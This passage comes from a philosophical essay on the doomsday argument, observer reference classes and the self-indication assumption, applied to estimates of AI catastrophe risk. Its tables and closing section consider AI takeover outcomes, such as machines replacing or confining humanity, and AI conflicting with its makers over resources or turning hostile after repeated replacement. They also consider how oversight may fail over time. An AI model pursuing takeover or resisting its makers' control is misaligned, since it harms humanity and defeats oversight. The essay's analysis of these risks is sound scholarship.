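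Counting observer-moments instead of observers could make a great difference when some observers are machines. A single conscious machine that replaced humanity would add only one observer, but it could add an enormous number of observer-moments. Bostrom suggests measuring these moments in subjective time, so that a mind on a fast computer has more of them per second than the same mind on a slow one. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would live through a million subjective years in each calendar year, so about 8,300 such machines would have as much experience each year as the 8.3 billion people alive today.

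### How similar later minds must be

Limiting the class to humans needs some justification, though it looks like a sensible compromise. Bostrom requires members to be similar in relevant respects. People or machines in the distant future may have different beliefs, concerns and "neural or computational structures". In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he calls it "a very strong assumption" that all of them belong in our class. He thinks rationality doesn't require us to make that assumption, so the doomsday argument persuades only people who already accept a very inclusive class.

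Bostrom adds in a footnote that the argument needs only a moderately inclusive reference class to give evidence against a vast future full of people in states very like ours, but a much wider one to give evidence against a vast future with any kind of descendants. So the case against a galaxy full of people like us rests on a weaker assumption than the case against a galaxy full of machines.

Olum considers the suggestion that later observers don't belong in the reference class because they no longer wonder how large civilisations become. He replies by comparing this to the search for the Higgs boson. When he wrote in 2004, physicists hadn't found the particle, but they had ruled out some masses at which their accelerators would probably have produced it. Civilisations that have already found it no longer wonder about its mass. If we exclude them for that reason, our failure to find it becomes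 typical of the class, and we can't infer anything about its mass from that failure. Olum can't see what would justify excluding members of galaxy-wide civilisations from one question but keeping the discoverers of the Higgs in the other.

This seems right for descendants who think as we do and know more, but it is less convincing for machines, which may differ from us in much more than their knowledge.

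Another of Olum's replies concerns machines more directly. Even if most advanced civilisations consist of beings too unlike us to count, or even of a single individual, some civilisation might still colonise its galaxy without any fundamental change in its members. He concedes that this may be unlikely, but not as unlikely as one in a billion. If a surviving civilisation is a billion times larger than ours, but only 1% of survivors have members who resemble us, the average survivor still contains ten million times as many members of the class as our civilisation does, so excluding machines weakens the evidence but leaves it strong.

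If machines don't count as observers, our early position is evidence only that few civilisations fill galaxies with people like us. It isn't evidence about how many fill them with machines unless we think the two outcomes tend to occur together.

### Whether a large enough class makes the choice irrelevant

Brewer and colleagues argue that the reference-class problem is only apparent, because the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. They say a class need not involve consciousness, since we can also treat a rock as representative of other rocks. They therefore think we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether large language models, dogs, ants or aliens are conscious.

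The method conditions on two facts about a reasoner called Alice: someone with exactly her memories exists, and she is the one drawn from the class. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. If the class contains the people of both countries, the probability of her evidence is proportional to the Welsh share of their combined population.

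If we enlarge the class to everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, the Welsh share changes. It now equals the UK share of the new total multiplied by the Welsh share of the UK. Alice's birth is evidence that both shares are large. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the larger class changes only the proportions used to express what Alice learns, not what she learns.

They apply the same idea to the doomsday argument. Let n be the number of *Homo sapiens* who will ever live, G the number of members of the whole genus *Homo*, and f the fraction n/G. Alice knows her birth rank in our species, which rules out any n smaller than that rank. For the remaining possibilities, the probability of her evidence is proportional to

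1/n = 1/(f × G), if she is a random *Homo sapiens*

1/G = f × (1/n), if she is a random member of *Homo*

Brewer and colleagues say that Alice can run two doomsday arguments at once, one for the species and one for the genus, each with a factor of one over the total. The two expressions differ by the factor f, which they treat as a constant that doesn't affect conclusions about the genus but does matter for conclusions about the species or f itself.

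For AI, we usually want to know f. Here the species is humans and the genus is all thinking beings. According to one theory, 200 billion humans will live and nobody will follow them. According to another, 200 quadrillion conscious machines will follow those humans. Alice's evidence favours the theory without machines by a million to one if she is a random thinking being, but favours neither theory if she is a random human.

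Brewer and colleagues could reply that a class of only humans is too small for a question about machines, and their condition does exclude such a class. But the condition therefore requires anyone who asks about future machines to include those machines in the class, an assumption Bostrom considers very strong.

A class that is larger than necessary can also change the answer. Suppose we want to know whether there will be 200 billion thinking beings or 200 quadrillion, and we add 10^20 insects to the class. If both theories predict the same number of insects, the class is only 0.2% larger on the second theory. The odds favouring the smaller number of thinking beings then fall from 1,000,000:1 to 1.002:1. The classic doomsday argument fails for a similar reason when the class contains many other civilisations.

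Brewer and colleagues' claim holds if our beliefs about what share of the reference class thinks don't depend on how many thinking beings there are. It fails here because we know the number of insects but not their share of the class. Brewer and colleagues include an extra factor in their appendix for proportions that depend on one another, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes to future work.

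With the narrowest class, the factor of 1/n disappears. If Alice is the only member, she is certain to be drawn, and she can infer from her birth rank only that at least that many people will live. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge this and call such results incorrect, because the same choice can lead to excessive confidence that the universe is full of life. This may be a good reason to use a larger class, but it also confirms that the result depends on the choice of class.

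### Which AI outcomes count as short-lived

"Short-lived" and "long-lived" refer to how many members of the class a civilisation contains. The table applies these terms to possible outcomes of AI.

| Outcome | Who follows | If humans count | If all thinking beings count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and leaves no successor | Nobody | Short-lived | Short-lived |
| Machines without experience replace us | Machines only | Short-lived | Short-lived, if observers need experience |
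| Vast numbers of conscious machines replace us | Machines only | Short-lived | Long-lived |
| Machines permanently confine a small humanity | A few humans at a time | Short-lived, unless it lasts extremely long | The same, unless many of the machines count |
| Humanity flourishes and spreads | Vast numbers of humans | Long-lived | Long-lived |
| A good future passes to conscious machines | Mostly machines | Short-lived | Long-lived |
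| A disaster kills many, but growth resumes | Vast numbers of humans | Long-lived | Long-lived |

Under the narrowest reference class, no later beings count, so every civilisation that matches ours up to now contributes the same number of observers, whatever happens to it afterwards.

Whether unconscious machines count depends on what makes something an observer. A language model can already produce the question "Where do I stand among beings like me?" If that is enough, a civilisation could count as long-lived because of its vast numbers of unconscious machines. In *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin prefers to count only observers who know about the doomsday argument. Language models can explain the argument, so this class could also include unconscious machines.

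The confinement row depends on time as well as population size. The earlier example's stable population of ten million would need about 94 million years to produce a hundred times as many people as have lived so far. Its civilisation would then count as large, even though its members had never been free.

The table also shows that a short-lived civilisation can still be a happy one. Bostrom's FAQ uses "doomsday" in a technical sense, to mean the moment when no members of the reference class remain. If the class is narrow, this might happen because people have developed into a more advanced form of life, which Bostrom would welcome. If the class includes those successors, the argument suggests that there won't be very many of them, and doomsday means the extinction of all intelligent life.

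The choice of which beings count as observers can reverse D's effect on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Suppose you believe that all civilisations share one of three fates. Before considering D, you give 10% to extinction from a cause other than AI, 40% to an AI catastrophe (an unwanted takeover by conscious machines), and 50% to a flourishing future with vast numbers of people. The second and third would each produce a million times as many observers as the first.

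| Class | Probability of AI catastrophe after D |
|---|---|
| Observers indistinguishable from you | 40% |
| All humans | 80% |
| All thinking beings | 0.0004% |

If only humans count as observers, D almost rules out the flourishing future, and takeover remains four times as probable as extinction from another cause. If machines count too, D makes both flourishing and takeover extremely improbable, so extinction from another cause is almost certain. The effect is this strong because every civilisation shares one fate, but even a milder prior could raise or lower the estimate of takeover risk depending on whether machines count.

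The fact that we are human could even be evidence about whether machines are conscious. Brewer and colleagues note that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of all conscious beings. The evidence is strong if the possible shares are far enough apart. Suppose you are sure that civilisations everywhere will build a million machines for every person, and you give even odds to whether those machines are conscious. If every conscious being counts as an observer, finding yourself human makes the odds a million to one that the machines are not conscious. This calculation uses no facts about how computers or brains work, which is a good reason to distrust it.

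### Whether typicality rules out a civilisation of machines

An essay on thinking machines published by Edge accepts a class of this kind. Its author argues that we are probably typical of any collection of intelligent beings, provided we define it by general criteria and don't design it to make us special. We would then have only about a 0.1% chance of being among the first 0.1% of intelligent objects on Earth, whether human or artificial. The essay concludes that humans are extremely unlikely to last for many millions of years, or to be replaced by a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of machines, because either future would place us among the very first intelligent observers on Earth.

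*The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) argues that if technological civilisations commonly build machine minds that outlast them or spread further, a random observer in a large universe may well be artificial. We are not artificial, so either such machines are uncommon or we shouldn't treat ourselves as random members of a class that includes them.

The Edge essay supports the first conclusion, and its ban on specially designed classes is a reasonable safeguard. Humans may be unusual in having ten fingers, it notes, but we can't treat such a feature as surprising after we have noticed it. Someone who excludes machines merely to avoid an unwelcome conclusion makes a similar mistake. But Bostrom's doubt would remain even if the conclusion were welcome, because minds that run on different hardware and think about different things might be different enough to leave out, and the ban doesn't settle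 whether they are.

The claim that a machine civilisation is "extremely unlikely" also depends on the prior. In the example of Wales and the United States, Brewer and colleagues start with a uniform prior for the Welsh share. Learning that Alice was born in Wales then raises the chance that Wales is the larger country from 50% to 75%. With the same prior for humans and machines, finding yourself human would raise the chance that humans are the majority by the same amount. Being human is much stronger evidence against a future with a million machines for every human, but someone with strong independent reasons to believe in that future could still expect it.

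The essay also compares us only with observers on Earth. If the class includes observers in many other civilisations, our early position counts only against theories in which large machine civilisations are common, not against one arising here in particular. The essay allows for many civilisations elsewhere and argues that they are unlikely to last much longer than ours. But even under the uniform prior of Gerig and colleagues, ours would still have a 7% chance of becoming a million times larger, and that larger civilisation could be one of machines.

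The essay argues that we can't infer from typicality whether AI will cause our end, since many other things could. It suggests studying distant planetary systems to find out whether intelligent machines usually replace their makers, because a machine civilisation that spread widely might be visible there.

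## Whether existing at all counts as evidence

The self-indication assumption (SIA) treats your existence as evidence for theories with more observers. Combined with the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it removes all of the universal doomsday argument's evidence against long-lived civilisations. Whether machines count as observers therefore matters to the argument only if you reject SIA.

### How SIA cancels universal doomsday

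On any theory, a random observer finds datum D with probability N_S/n, where N_S is the number of people in a short-lived civilisation and n is the average number per civilisation. If the rival theories agree on how many civilisations exist, SIA multiplies the probability of each by its own n. The two factors together are

n × (N_S/n) = N_S

which is the same for every theory, so D and your existence together leave the prior unchanged.

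For example, suppose R is a million, and a thousandth of civilisations survive on one theory while half survive on another. The average civilisation is then about 500 times larger on the second theory. D favours the first theory by about 500 to 1, and existing at all favours the second by the same amount, so the two cancel. If someone starts with a uniform prior for f_L and D lowers their estimate of our survival from 50% to 7%, counting their existence as evidence raises it back to 50%.

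The 2006 restriction lets the doomsday argument raise the probability of dangers to all civilisations, but not of dangers to ours alone. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the argument raises neither, so the restriction makes no difference. If someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, the argument gives them no reason to change that estimate, whether AI threatens civilisations everywhere or only ours.

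Knobe and colleagues acknowledge that SIA "cancels all forms of doomsday argument", but they call it controversial and set it aside. Olum, a coauthor, had already defended SIA, so he helped derive a conclusion that his own view cancels. Gerig and colleagues, who disagree among themselves about SIA, also worked out what follows from denying it.

SIA does have an effect when theories disagree about the number of civilisations, because it favours theories with more civilisations at our stage. This effect becomes important when combined with the absence of visible aliens.

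### The case for SIA

Ćirković writes in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that even Dieks, who introduced the idea that existing at all counts as evidence, has strong reservations about it. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, accept that our existing now favours an early end for humanity, but hold that in simple cases the fact that we exist at all cancels this effect.

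Olum supports SIA with a thought experiment that has two versions. Many volunteers sit in separate waiting rooms while an experimenter tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she moves ten of them to numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, she moves a thousand. In the first version, she picks them at random. If she picks you, the probability of tails is 99%, because you were a hundred times as likely to be picked on tails as on heads. If you then learn that your room number is 10 or lower, the probability of tails returns to 50%.

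In the second version, she always includes you and puts you in one of the rooms at random. Being included is no evidence about the coin, but a low room number makes heads 99% likely. Olum expects everyone to agree on the answers for both versions, but people dispute which version resembles being born.

Olum chooses the first version because it treats all the participants alike. In the second, at most ten people could have had a guaranteed place, so if the coin lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand had none. Olum argues that to reject SIA, you must think that you had to exist and that most other people did not have to. A critic could answer that birth resembles neither version, since nobody is in a pool of possible people before being born.

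Olum also objects to a sudden jump under SSA alone. Suppose God flips a fair coin and creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. Under SSA, the probability of heads stays at 50% as the smaller number falls to one, then drops to zero when that number reaches zero. With SIA, the probability falls smoothly. The jump seems less strange if the evidence is only that somebody exists, because one person is enough to make that true.

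Other arguments for SIA concern the odd powers that SSA seems to give us. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. Humanity resolves to colonise space if the star explodes, multiplying the total number of people by 1,000. An explosion would then make us extraordinarily early among all people, so under SSA alone its probability falls from 90% to about 0.9%. The resolution has this effect even if the star has already exploded and the light has not yet arrived.

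Olum calls such backward causation ridiculous. Ćirković replies that it involves no contradiction, because nobody can use the effect to prevent its own cause, but this shows only that it is possible, not that it is believable. In a universe with many civilisations, the problem mostly disappears even without SIA. The explosion threatens only us, so the cancellation for particular dooms applies and the explosion's probability stays at 90%.

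### The presumptuous philosopher

In Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. The first implies a trillion trillion observers and the second a trillion times as many. The theories are otherwise equally plausible, and a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, regard this as close to a proof that SIA is absurd.

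Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories were equally likely beforehand, but they may not have been. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if the stranger offers $10 million. You must therefore think the chance of payment falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Olum suggests that a theory's prior probability might similarly fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

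Bostrom and Ćirković find no such preference for small universes among cosmologists. They argue that scientists favour theories with few independent assumptions, not theories with little matter. They also change the story so that the two theories agree on the size of the universe and differ only in how densely observers fill it. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 on the denser theory and loses when an experiment favours the sparser one. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but the philosopher began with odds of a trillion to one in favour of the denser theory. After losing, he therefore still gives the sparser theory only one chance in a million, and he accepts the same bet again.

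The second story is closer to universal doomsday, where rival theories also differ in how many observers each region contains. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) thinks the philosopher is right in the second story and that no clear conclusion is possible in the first.

Neal's reason is that friends with the same information should agree. Suppose theory A has ten observers of type X and ten of type Y, while theory B has ten of type X and a thousand of type Y. Each X is paired with one Y. An X whose reference class contains only her own type expects a partner on either theory, so she stays at even odds. Her partner, whose reference class contains only type Y, was certain to have a partner on theory A but had only a 1% chance on theory B, and therefore favours A by 100 to 1. Under SIA, the partner would have started out favouring B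 by 100 to 1, so both would end at even odds.

The friends can also agree without SIA if their reference class contains both types, but they then favour theory A by about 50 to 1. Neal's test is therefore stronger evidence against SSA with narrow reference classes than against SSA in general.

Rejecting SIA also leads to presumptuous conclusions. Gerig imagines that we find traces of an extinct alien civilisation, which had a trillion times as many members under one theory as under another. Under SSA alone, with the aliens in the reference class, a philosopher can conclude that the smaller number is about a trillion times more likely, just from the fact that she is human. SIA removes this preference. It also favours no theory of how many civilisations survive over another, because the additional observers all live later than we do and none of them could find D.

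But the same neutrality can look wrong when a theory makes a successful prediction. Leslie's example is a theory that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy. The Sun turns out to be at that distance, which seems to support the theory strongly over one in which planets form everywhere. Under SIA, however, the second theory starts out more probable because it allows more observers, and the Sun's position only makes the two equally probable. Olum admits that this is counterintuitive but accepts it. He argues that if some galaxies had planets everywhere and an equal number had them only at that distance, half of the planets at that distance would be in galaxies of each kind.

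### When your existence is nearly certain

Gerig accepts the idea behind SIA but argues that it stops helping once the universe is large enough. He treats each existing person as a random draw from N possible people. If a theory creates x people, the chance that you are among them is

P(you exist) = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^x

When x is much smaller than N, this is about x/N, so doubling the number of people doubles your chance of existing. When x is much larger than N, the probability is already close to 1, so adding people barely raises it. Gerig credits Neal with noticing this first.

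He applies it to his story of numbered rooms, where each civilisation has ten people if the Devil exists and a million if not. There may be only one civilisation, or so many that every possible person almost certainly exists. You start by treating the four combinations as equally likely, then find yourself in room 7. For N, Gerig takes 2^(10^15), a number based on the possible connections in a human brain. Your chance of existing is practically zero if there is only one civilisation, which leaves two serious candidates:

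Many small civilisations: 1/4 × 1 × 1/10 = 1/40

Many large civilisations: 1/4 × 1 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/4,000,000

The first is 100,000 times more likely, so you should be 99.999% sure that there are many civilisations, all of them small, which fully restores the update that SIA had cancelled.

The change is gradual. Suppose the universe contains enough small civilisations to give you a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing. If they were all large instead, you would almost certainly exist. Your existence then favours large civilisations by 1,000 to 1, while your room number favours small ones by 100,000 to 1. Together, they favour small civilisations by about 100 to 1.

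Gerig's N is about 1 followed by 300 trillion zeros, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A universe can therefore contain more than enough civilisations to cancel the classic argument and still be far too small for Gerig's reply. In the infinite universe of Knobe and colleagues, every possible person exists, so the reply applies.

The argument also needs a second random draw. Gerig assumes that each possible person may have many instances, which can differ in hair colour or even species, and that you are a random one of your instances. Your early position is surprising only if your possible instances include someone who lives late in a galactic civilisation.

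The Sleeping Beauty problem, which Neal discusses, tests whether additional instances of an observer count as evidence when the observer is certain to exist. An experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wakes her on Monday and puts her back to sleep. If a fair coin landed tails, the experimenter uses a drug to erase her memory of Monday and wakes her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, how likely is heads?

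Beauty was certain to wake at least once, so Gerig's reasoning about existence suggests that her probability for heads should be 1/2. But if the experiment is repeated many times, only a third of the awakenings follow heads, and Neal considers the case for 1/3 conclusive. He imagines offering Beauty a bet at every awakening that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She would refuse it if she thought heads 50% likely, but if she always accepts, she gains an average of 50 cents per experiment. Anyone persuaded by this should also doubt that the number of instances of you stops mattering once you are sure to exist. A defender of 1/2 can reply that Beauty profits only because she bets twice when the coin lands tails.

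### What SIA means in an infinite universe

The usual form of SIA has no upper limit, which makes infinity hard to handle. Bostrom (1998), in *Re*, a message to a mailing list, pointed out that SIA makes an infinite universe certain if one is possible. Robin Hanson replied that this requires a prior probability above zero. If an infinite universe has such a prior, SIA gives zero probability to every theory with finitely many observers. The remaining theories all have infinitely many, so SIA can't rank them by their number of observers.

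One solution is to multiply each theory's probability by the density of observers it predicts. We can measure that density, the number of observers per unit of volume, using the growing spheres that Knobe and colleagues use to define frequencies. If two theories agree on how densely civilisations occur, the ratio of their observer densities equals the ratio of their average civilisation sizes. The earlier calculation then still works, and SIA again cancels the universal doomsday argument.

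However, this gives up the simplest reason for SIA, that more observers give you more chances to exist. In an infinite universe where every possible history occurs, you exist somewhere even if observers are very rare. Someone who uses the density of observers instead needs Olum's principle that we should treat possible observers like actual ones. If two equally large regions existed and one had a thousand times as many observers, you would expect to be in that one. Olum would reason the same way about two possible universes, only one of which is real.

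The choice of volume is also partly arbitrary. Suppose two theories differ only in that galaxies are twice as far apart on the first. The first then has an eighth as many observers per cubic light year but just as many per galaxy, so SIA favours the second by eight to one if we count by volume and favours neither if we count by galaxy. This doesn't affect universal doomsday if the theories differ only in what happens to civilisations after they reach our stage, because both ways of counting then give the same ratio.

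Bartha and Hitchcock suggest that more complex cases require non-standard probability measures. Ordinary probability theory can't give infinitely many people equal chances in a lottery, because the chances would add up to either zero or infinity. Non-standard measures might allow such a lottery, but they would not settle whether a higher density of observers is evidence for a theory.

### Conditioning on everything you remember

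Neal proposes to avoid both SSA and SIA with a rule called full non-indexical conditioning. Under this rule, you update on the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists, but not on the fact that this person is you.

He illustrates it with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 participants, with each number equally likely. You take part, toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that someone got this sequence, 20 participants become about seven times as likely as one. But you also know that this person has your hair colour, went to your school and shares your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that someone matching all of this took part is almost exactly proportional to the number of participants, so 20 participants become about 20 times as likely as one, which is also the answer SIA gives.

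Under this rule, D is not evidence about how many civilisations survive. The chance that someone has your memories depends on how many civilisations reach our century, and people born a million years later can't have those memories. The rule doesn't use a reference class, so the choice of one doesn't matter.

A very large universe is again a problem. If every possible history occurs, every theory implies that someone has your memories, so D favours no theory. But no laboratory result favours a theory either, which is the same fault that counts against the narrowest reference class. Neal therefore develops the rule for universes that probably don't contain two people with identical memories. The rule needs an addition before anyone can use it in the universe that Knobe and colleagues describe.

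Brewer and colleagues use full indexical conditioning, which adds to Neal's rule the fact that their reasoner, Alice, is the one drawn at random from the reference class. They add this because Neal's rule seems to favor theories with abundant life too strongly. In their example, Alice's prior gives equal weight to each factor of ten for the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Under Neal's rule, her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand. When she also takes the random draw into account, she learns only that the universe probably produces at least one observer.

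The random draw also restores universal doomsday. The probability that a random observer has Alice's memories is the expected number of people with those memories divided by the total number of observers. The expected number is proportional to the number of civilisations that reach her century, so the probability is proportional to 1/n, where n is again the average size of a civilisation. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin calculated this shift, which doesn't depend on the size of the universe.

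Neal anticipated such a rule in 2006 and objected that it seems to require each person to have a mystical "essence" besides their memories. Brewer and colleagues answer that the draw need not describe a real event. They imagine a professor who can't predict which observer in the universe will use her program, which makes inferences from its user's memories. This makes the draw less mysterious, but it doesn't show that Alice, who knows who she is, should share the professor's ignorance.

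### Lacki's Noonday Argument

Lacki (2021) aims to show what gives doomsday reasoning its force in *The Noonday Argument*. In the paper's example, a student asks a teacher how many people are yet to be born. The teacher answers that we should not expect to live at the centre of history. Since 109 billion people have been born so far, we can be 95% confident that the number still to come is not between roughly 98 and 120 billion. The teacher accepts any other number, including zero and infinity.

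The teacher's reasoning is as valid as Gott's, which excludes the beginning and end of history instead of the middle. So the idea that we don't live at a special time can't rule out a long future. Lacki argues that the conclusion of the Bayesian version comes entirely from the probability of 1/N that SSA assigns to each place among N people, which penalises any theory with more observers, whether or not they have an order.

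Lacki thinks this leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being. The reasoning favors a world containing only you over a world of 109 billion people by a factor of 109 billion. Someone who gave solipsism a prior chance of one in a trillion would raise it to about 10%. Brewer and colleagues accept a mild form of this result. They note that solipsism makes Alice's evidence more probable than any other theory does, but they call that evidence weak.

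Lacki also rejects SIA, pointing out that nobody starts out thinking a galactic future is 10^20 times more likely than extinction by 2100. In his framework, facts about your position only determine how much weight to give different possible locations when you assess your evidence. They don't directly count for or against a physical theory, so you can't use D to work out how many civilisations survive. An outsider who picked a member of a civilisation at random could still use that person's birth rank to estimate the civilisation's size, because a random draw would really have taken place.

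The table shows how each rule uses D to revise an estimate of the fraction of civilisations that survive. It assumes that there are many civilisations and that their number is the same under each theory.

| Rule | Universe without duplicates of you | Infinite universe |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| SSA with SIA | No change | No change, if SIA compares densities |
| Gerig's draw from possible people | No change | Lowers it |
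| Neal's full non-indexical conditioning | No change | No change, but other data stop counting too |
| Full indexical conditioning | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Lacki's framework | No change | No change |

### Choosing an action instead of a probability

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory starts from what people in such situations should do, without first settling what they should believe. People in identical positions will make the same choice, so each should choose as if deciding for all. The best choice then depends on what they value.

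Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Each person in the first ten rooms, knowing only that their room number is 10 or lower, may buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If they all want to maximise everyone's total winnings, they should pay up to 50 cents, because ten people gain on heads and ten lose on tails. If they want to maximise the average winnings of everyone who exists, they should pay up to 99 cents, because on tails their losses are averaged over a thousand people.

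People who care about the total act as if SIA had cancelled the doomsday argument, and those who care about the average act as if the argument were correct. The two groups can still agree on the probability of heads. If many worlds existed, each with its own coin, people who care about the average would also pay only 50 cents. If all the worlds shared one coin, they would pay 99 cents again. The 2006 distinction between particular and universal doom therefore still affects the choices of people who care about averages, but not the choices of those who care about totals.

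### Importance in place of birth rank

Andreas Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* presents a doomsday argument that is meant to hold even under SIA. It replaces birth rank with importance, defined by how much a person's most consequential available action could be expected to change the value of human history. If the next few centuries determine whether humanity dies out or becomes safe for a very long time, people alive now are exceptionally important.

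Suppose 10 billion people live during this dangerous period and are the 10 billion most important people ever. If humanity ends early, after 100 billion people, they are the top 10%. If it survives and 100 trillion people live, they are the top 0.01%. A random person is therefore 1,000 times as likely to be among them if humanity ends early. Harris writes the update as odds in *Summary*. A 5% prior chance of extinction is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 19, or a 98% chance of extinction.

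SIA would normally cancel the factor of 1,000. Mogensen argues that the extra weight SIA gives to a larger population has already been cancelled by the evidence that you are here now, in a place and time that exactly one person occupies whether or not humanity survives. A random person is 1,000 times as likely to be that occupant if only 100 billion people ever live. Your birth rank then adds nothing, because your location already implies that you came before everyone who exists only if humanity survives. But your location doesn't imply that you are important, so your importance is new evidence, and SIA can't cancel it without being counted twice.

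This builds on Monton's *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank* (2002), which argues that the doomsday argument doesn't require you to know your birth rank. Bradley's *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* (2005) argues that Monton's attempt fails. Mogensen takes from Bradley the point that you can already infer what matters about your rank from your location.

The example's own numbers count against Mogensen's last step. Suppose you already know from your location that you are among the first 100 billion people. The chance that you are one of the 10 billion important ones is then 10% whether humanity ends early or survives, because the same people are important in both cases. Learning that you are important therefore leaves the odds of an early end unchanged. Your importance adds no evidence if your location makes it equally likely on both theories, even if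 your location doesn't imply it.

Mogensen leans towards a different way to avoid the conclusion: doubting that we can influence the long-run future. If nothing we do makes much difference, we are not unusually important, and a long future would not make our position surprising. Believing that the danger will never pass is less comforting, because with a constant 15% risk of extinction per century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting 450 years.

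The existence of many civilisations would also cancel the doomsday argument about ours, even without SIA. Suppose each civilisation has 10 billion important people during its dangerous period, whether it survives or not. If 90% of civilisations end early, 90% of important people live in those civilisations. If you learn that you are important, the chance that your civilisation will end early is therefore 90%, the same as the fraction of civilisations that do.

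Under SSA alone, being important would still favour theories on which few civilisations survive, by the same factor as D. But someone who has already updated on D learns nothing more about survival from being important, because on every such theory important people make up the same share of those who find D.

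## Whether AI threatens all civilisations or only ours

If you accept SSA but not SIA, our early position in history should raise your estimate of a danger only if that danger shortens the average life of civilisations. AI could be such a danger, because any species that builds learning machines may run into the same difficulties. But much of the danger could come from the particular companies and governments building AI on Earth, which have no influence on civilisations elsewhere.

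### One orbit or many asteroids

Knobe and colleagues explain the distinction with asteroids. The chance that one hits the Earth in the next century depends on how many asteroids the solar system contains and how likely each is to be on a collision course. If one is on a collision course purely by chance, that is a particular doom. Its orbit is unrelated to those of asteroids around other stars, so our birth rank gives us no reason to raise astronomers' estimate of the risk.

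Astronomers don't fully understand how planetary systems form, and the process may leave most systems like ours with similar numbers of asteroids. If those numbers are higher than we think, asteroids shorten the average life of civilisations everywhere. The doomsday argument makes this kind of universal doom more likely.

If we are unsure only of an asteroid's orbit, we can know exactly what fraction of planets like ours will be hit and still not know whether ours is one of them. If we are unsure how many asteroids there are, we don't know the fraction either. For any danger, we can ask whether we are unsure what fraction of civilisations like ours it will strike, or only whether ours is among them. An early birth rank is evidence about the fraction but not about which civilisation is ours, because every civilisation that gets this far has had people with our birth rank.

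The doomsday argument doesn't change a frequency we already know, just as learning a room number doesn't change anyone's opinion of a coin they know to be fair. *Doomsday and objective chance* (Thomas 2021) bases a reply to the argument on the philosopher David Lewis's principle that you should usually set your degree of belief equal to the known chance. This is hard to dispute for an asteroid whose orbit astronomers have measured well. It helps less with AI, because nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe.

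### Common and local parts of the risk

All civilisations probably find it difficult to give a learning system the goals they intend, because training selects for behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training. We don't know how serious this problem is, and if it is far worse than we thought, we should expect more civilisations to fail.

The companies leading AI this decade, the laws they operate under and the rivalry between the United States and China are specific to Earth. They may determine whether we survive, but learning that one company is careless gives us almost no evidence about the risk on other planets.

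The tendency to race could be common to all civilisations or particular to ours. If evolution nearly always produces intelligent species that divide into competing groups, then in most civilisations those groups will hurry to build AI before their rivals do. A species that has a single government, or is less competitive, might not. We have seen only one technological species, so we can't tell how typical it is.

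*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false. The table adds a judgement, not from the paper, about which parts are common to all civilisations and which are local to ours.

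| Route to survival | Main obstacle | Probably common | Probably local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: nobody can build AI that is powerful enough | More computing power keeps improving AI, and AI may improve itself | What physics and computation allow | Money and talent spent on research |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans dangerous research | Anyone who continues gains an advantage | Rivalry, if most species have it | Present states, treaties and accidents |
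| Alignment: the goals of powerful AI don't lead it to destroy us | Competition for resources and control | How training shapes goals | Developers' methods and how people treat AI |
| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Small risks add up over thousands of years | Whether safety can keep pace with capability | The quality of our institutions |

Of the four, the technical plateau is the most clearly common to all civilisations. If dangerous AI is scientifically impossible here, it is impossible everywhere. That would remove one cause of death from every civilisation, so datum D counts against a plateau. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI could threaten us without being superintelligent, so the plateau would also have to be quite low. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

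Bans look more local. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think one could result from careful reflection, from AI systems that persuade people to stop, or from an accident that frightens everyone. They compare such an accident to the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships. Such events depend on chance, but the obstacle to a ban is more general. Each developer keeps the profits of going ahead and shares the risk with everyone else. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that if worker unrest led Europe to ban AI development, the ban might have no effect on the United States or China. Discontented workers have little influence on foreign governments, and countries that carried on could expect faster growth. The same would be true on any planet with rival states.

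The risks from failures of alignment and oversight are partly shared by all civilisations and partly dependent on what each one does. Almost any goal requires resources, so powerful AI could come into conflict with its makers on any planet. Some makers may also give it reasons for hostility, for example by constantly destroying and replacing it. In any civilisation, small annual risks of oversight failing accumulate. A system of controls with a one in a thousand chance of fatal failure each year has only about a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. But the annual failure rate depends partly on how well a civilisation runs its controls.

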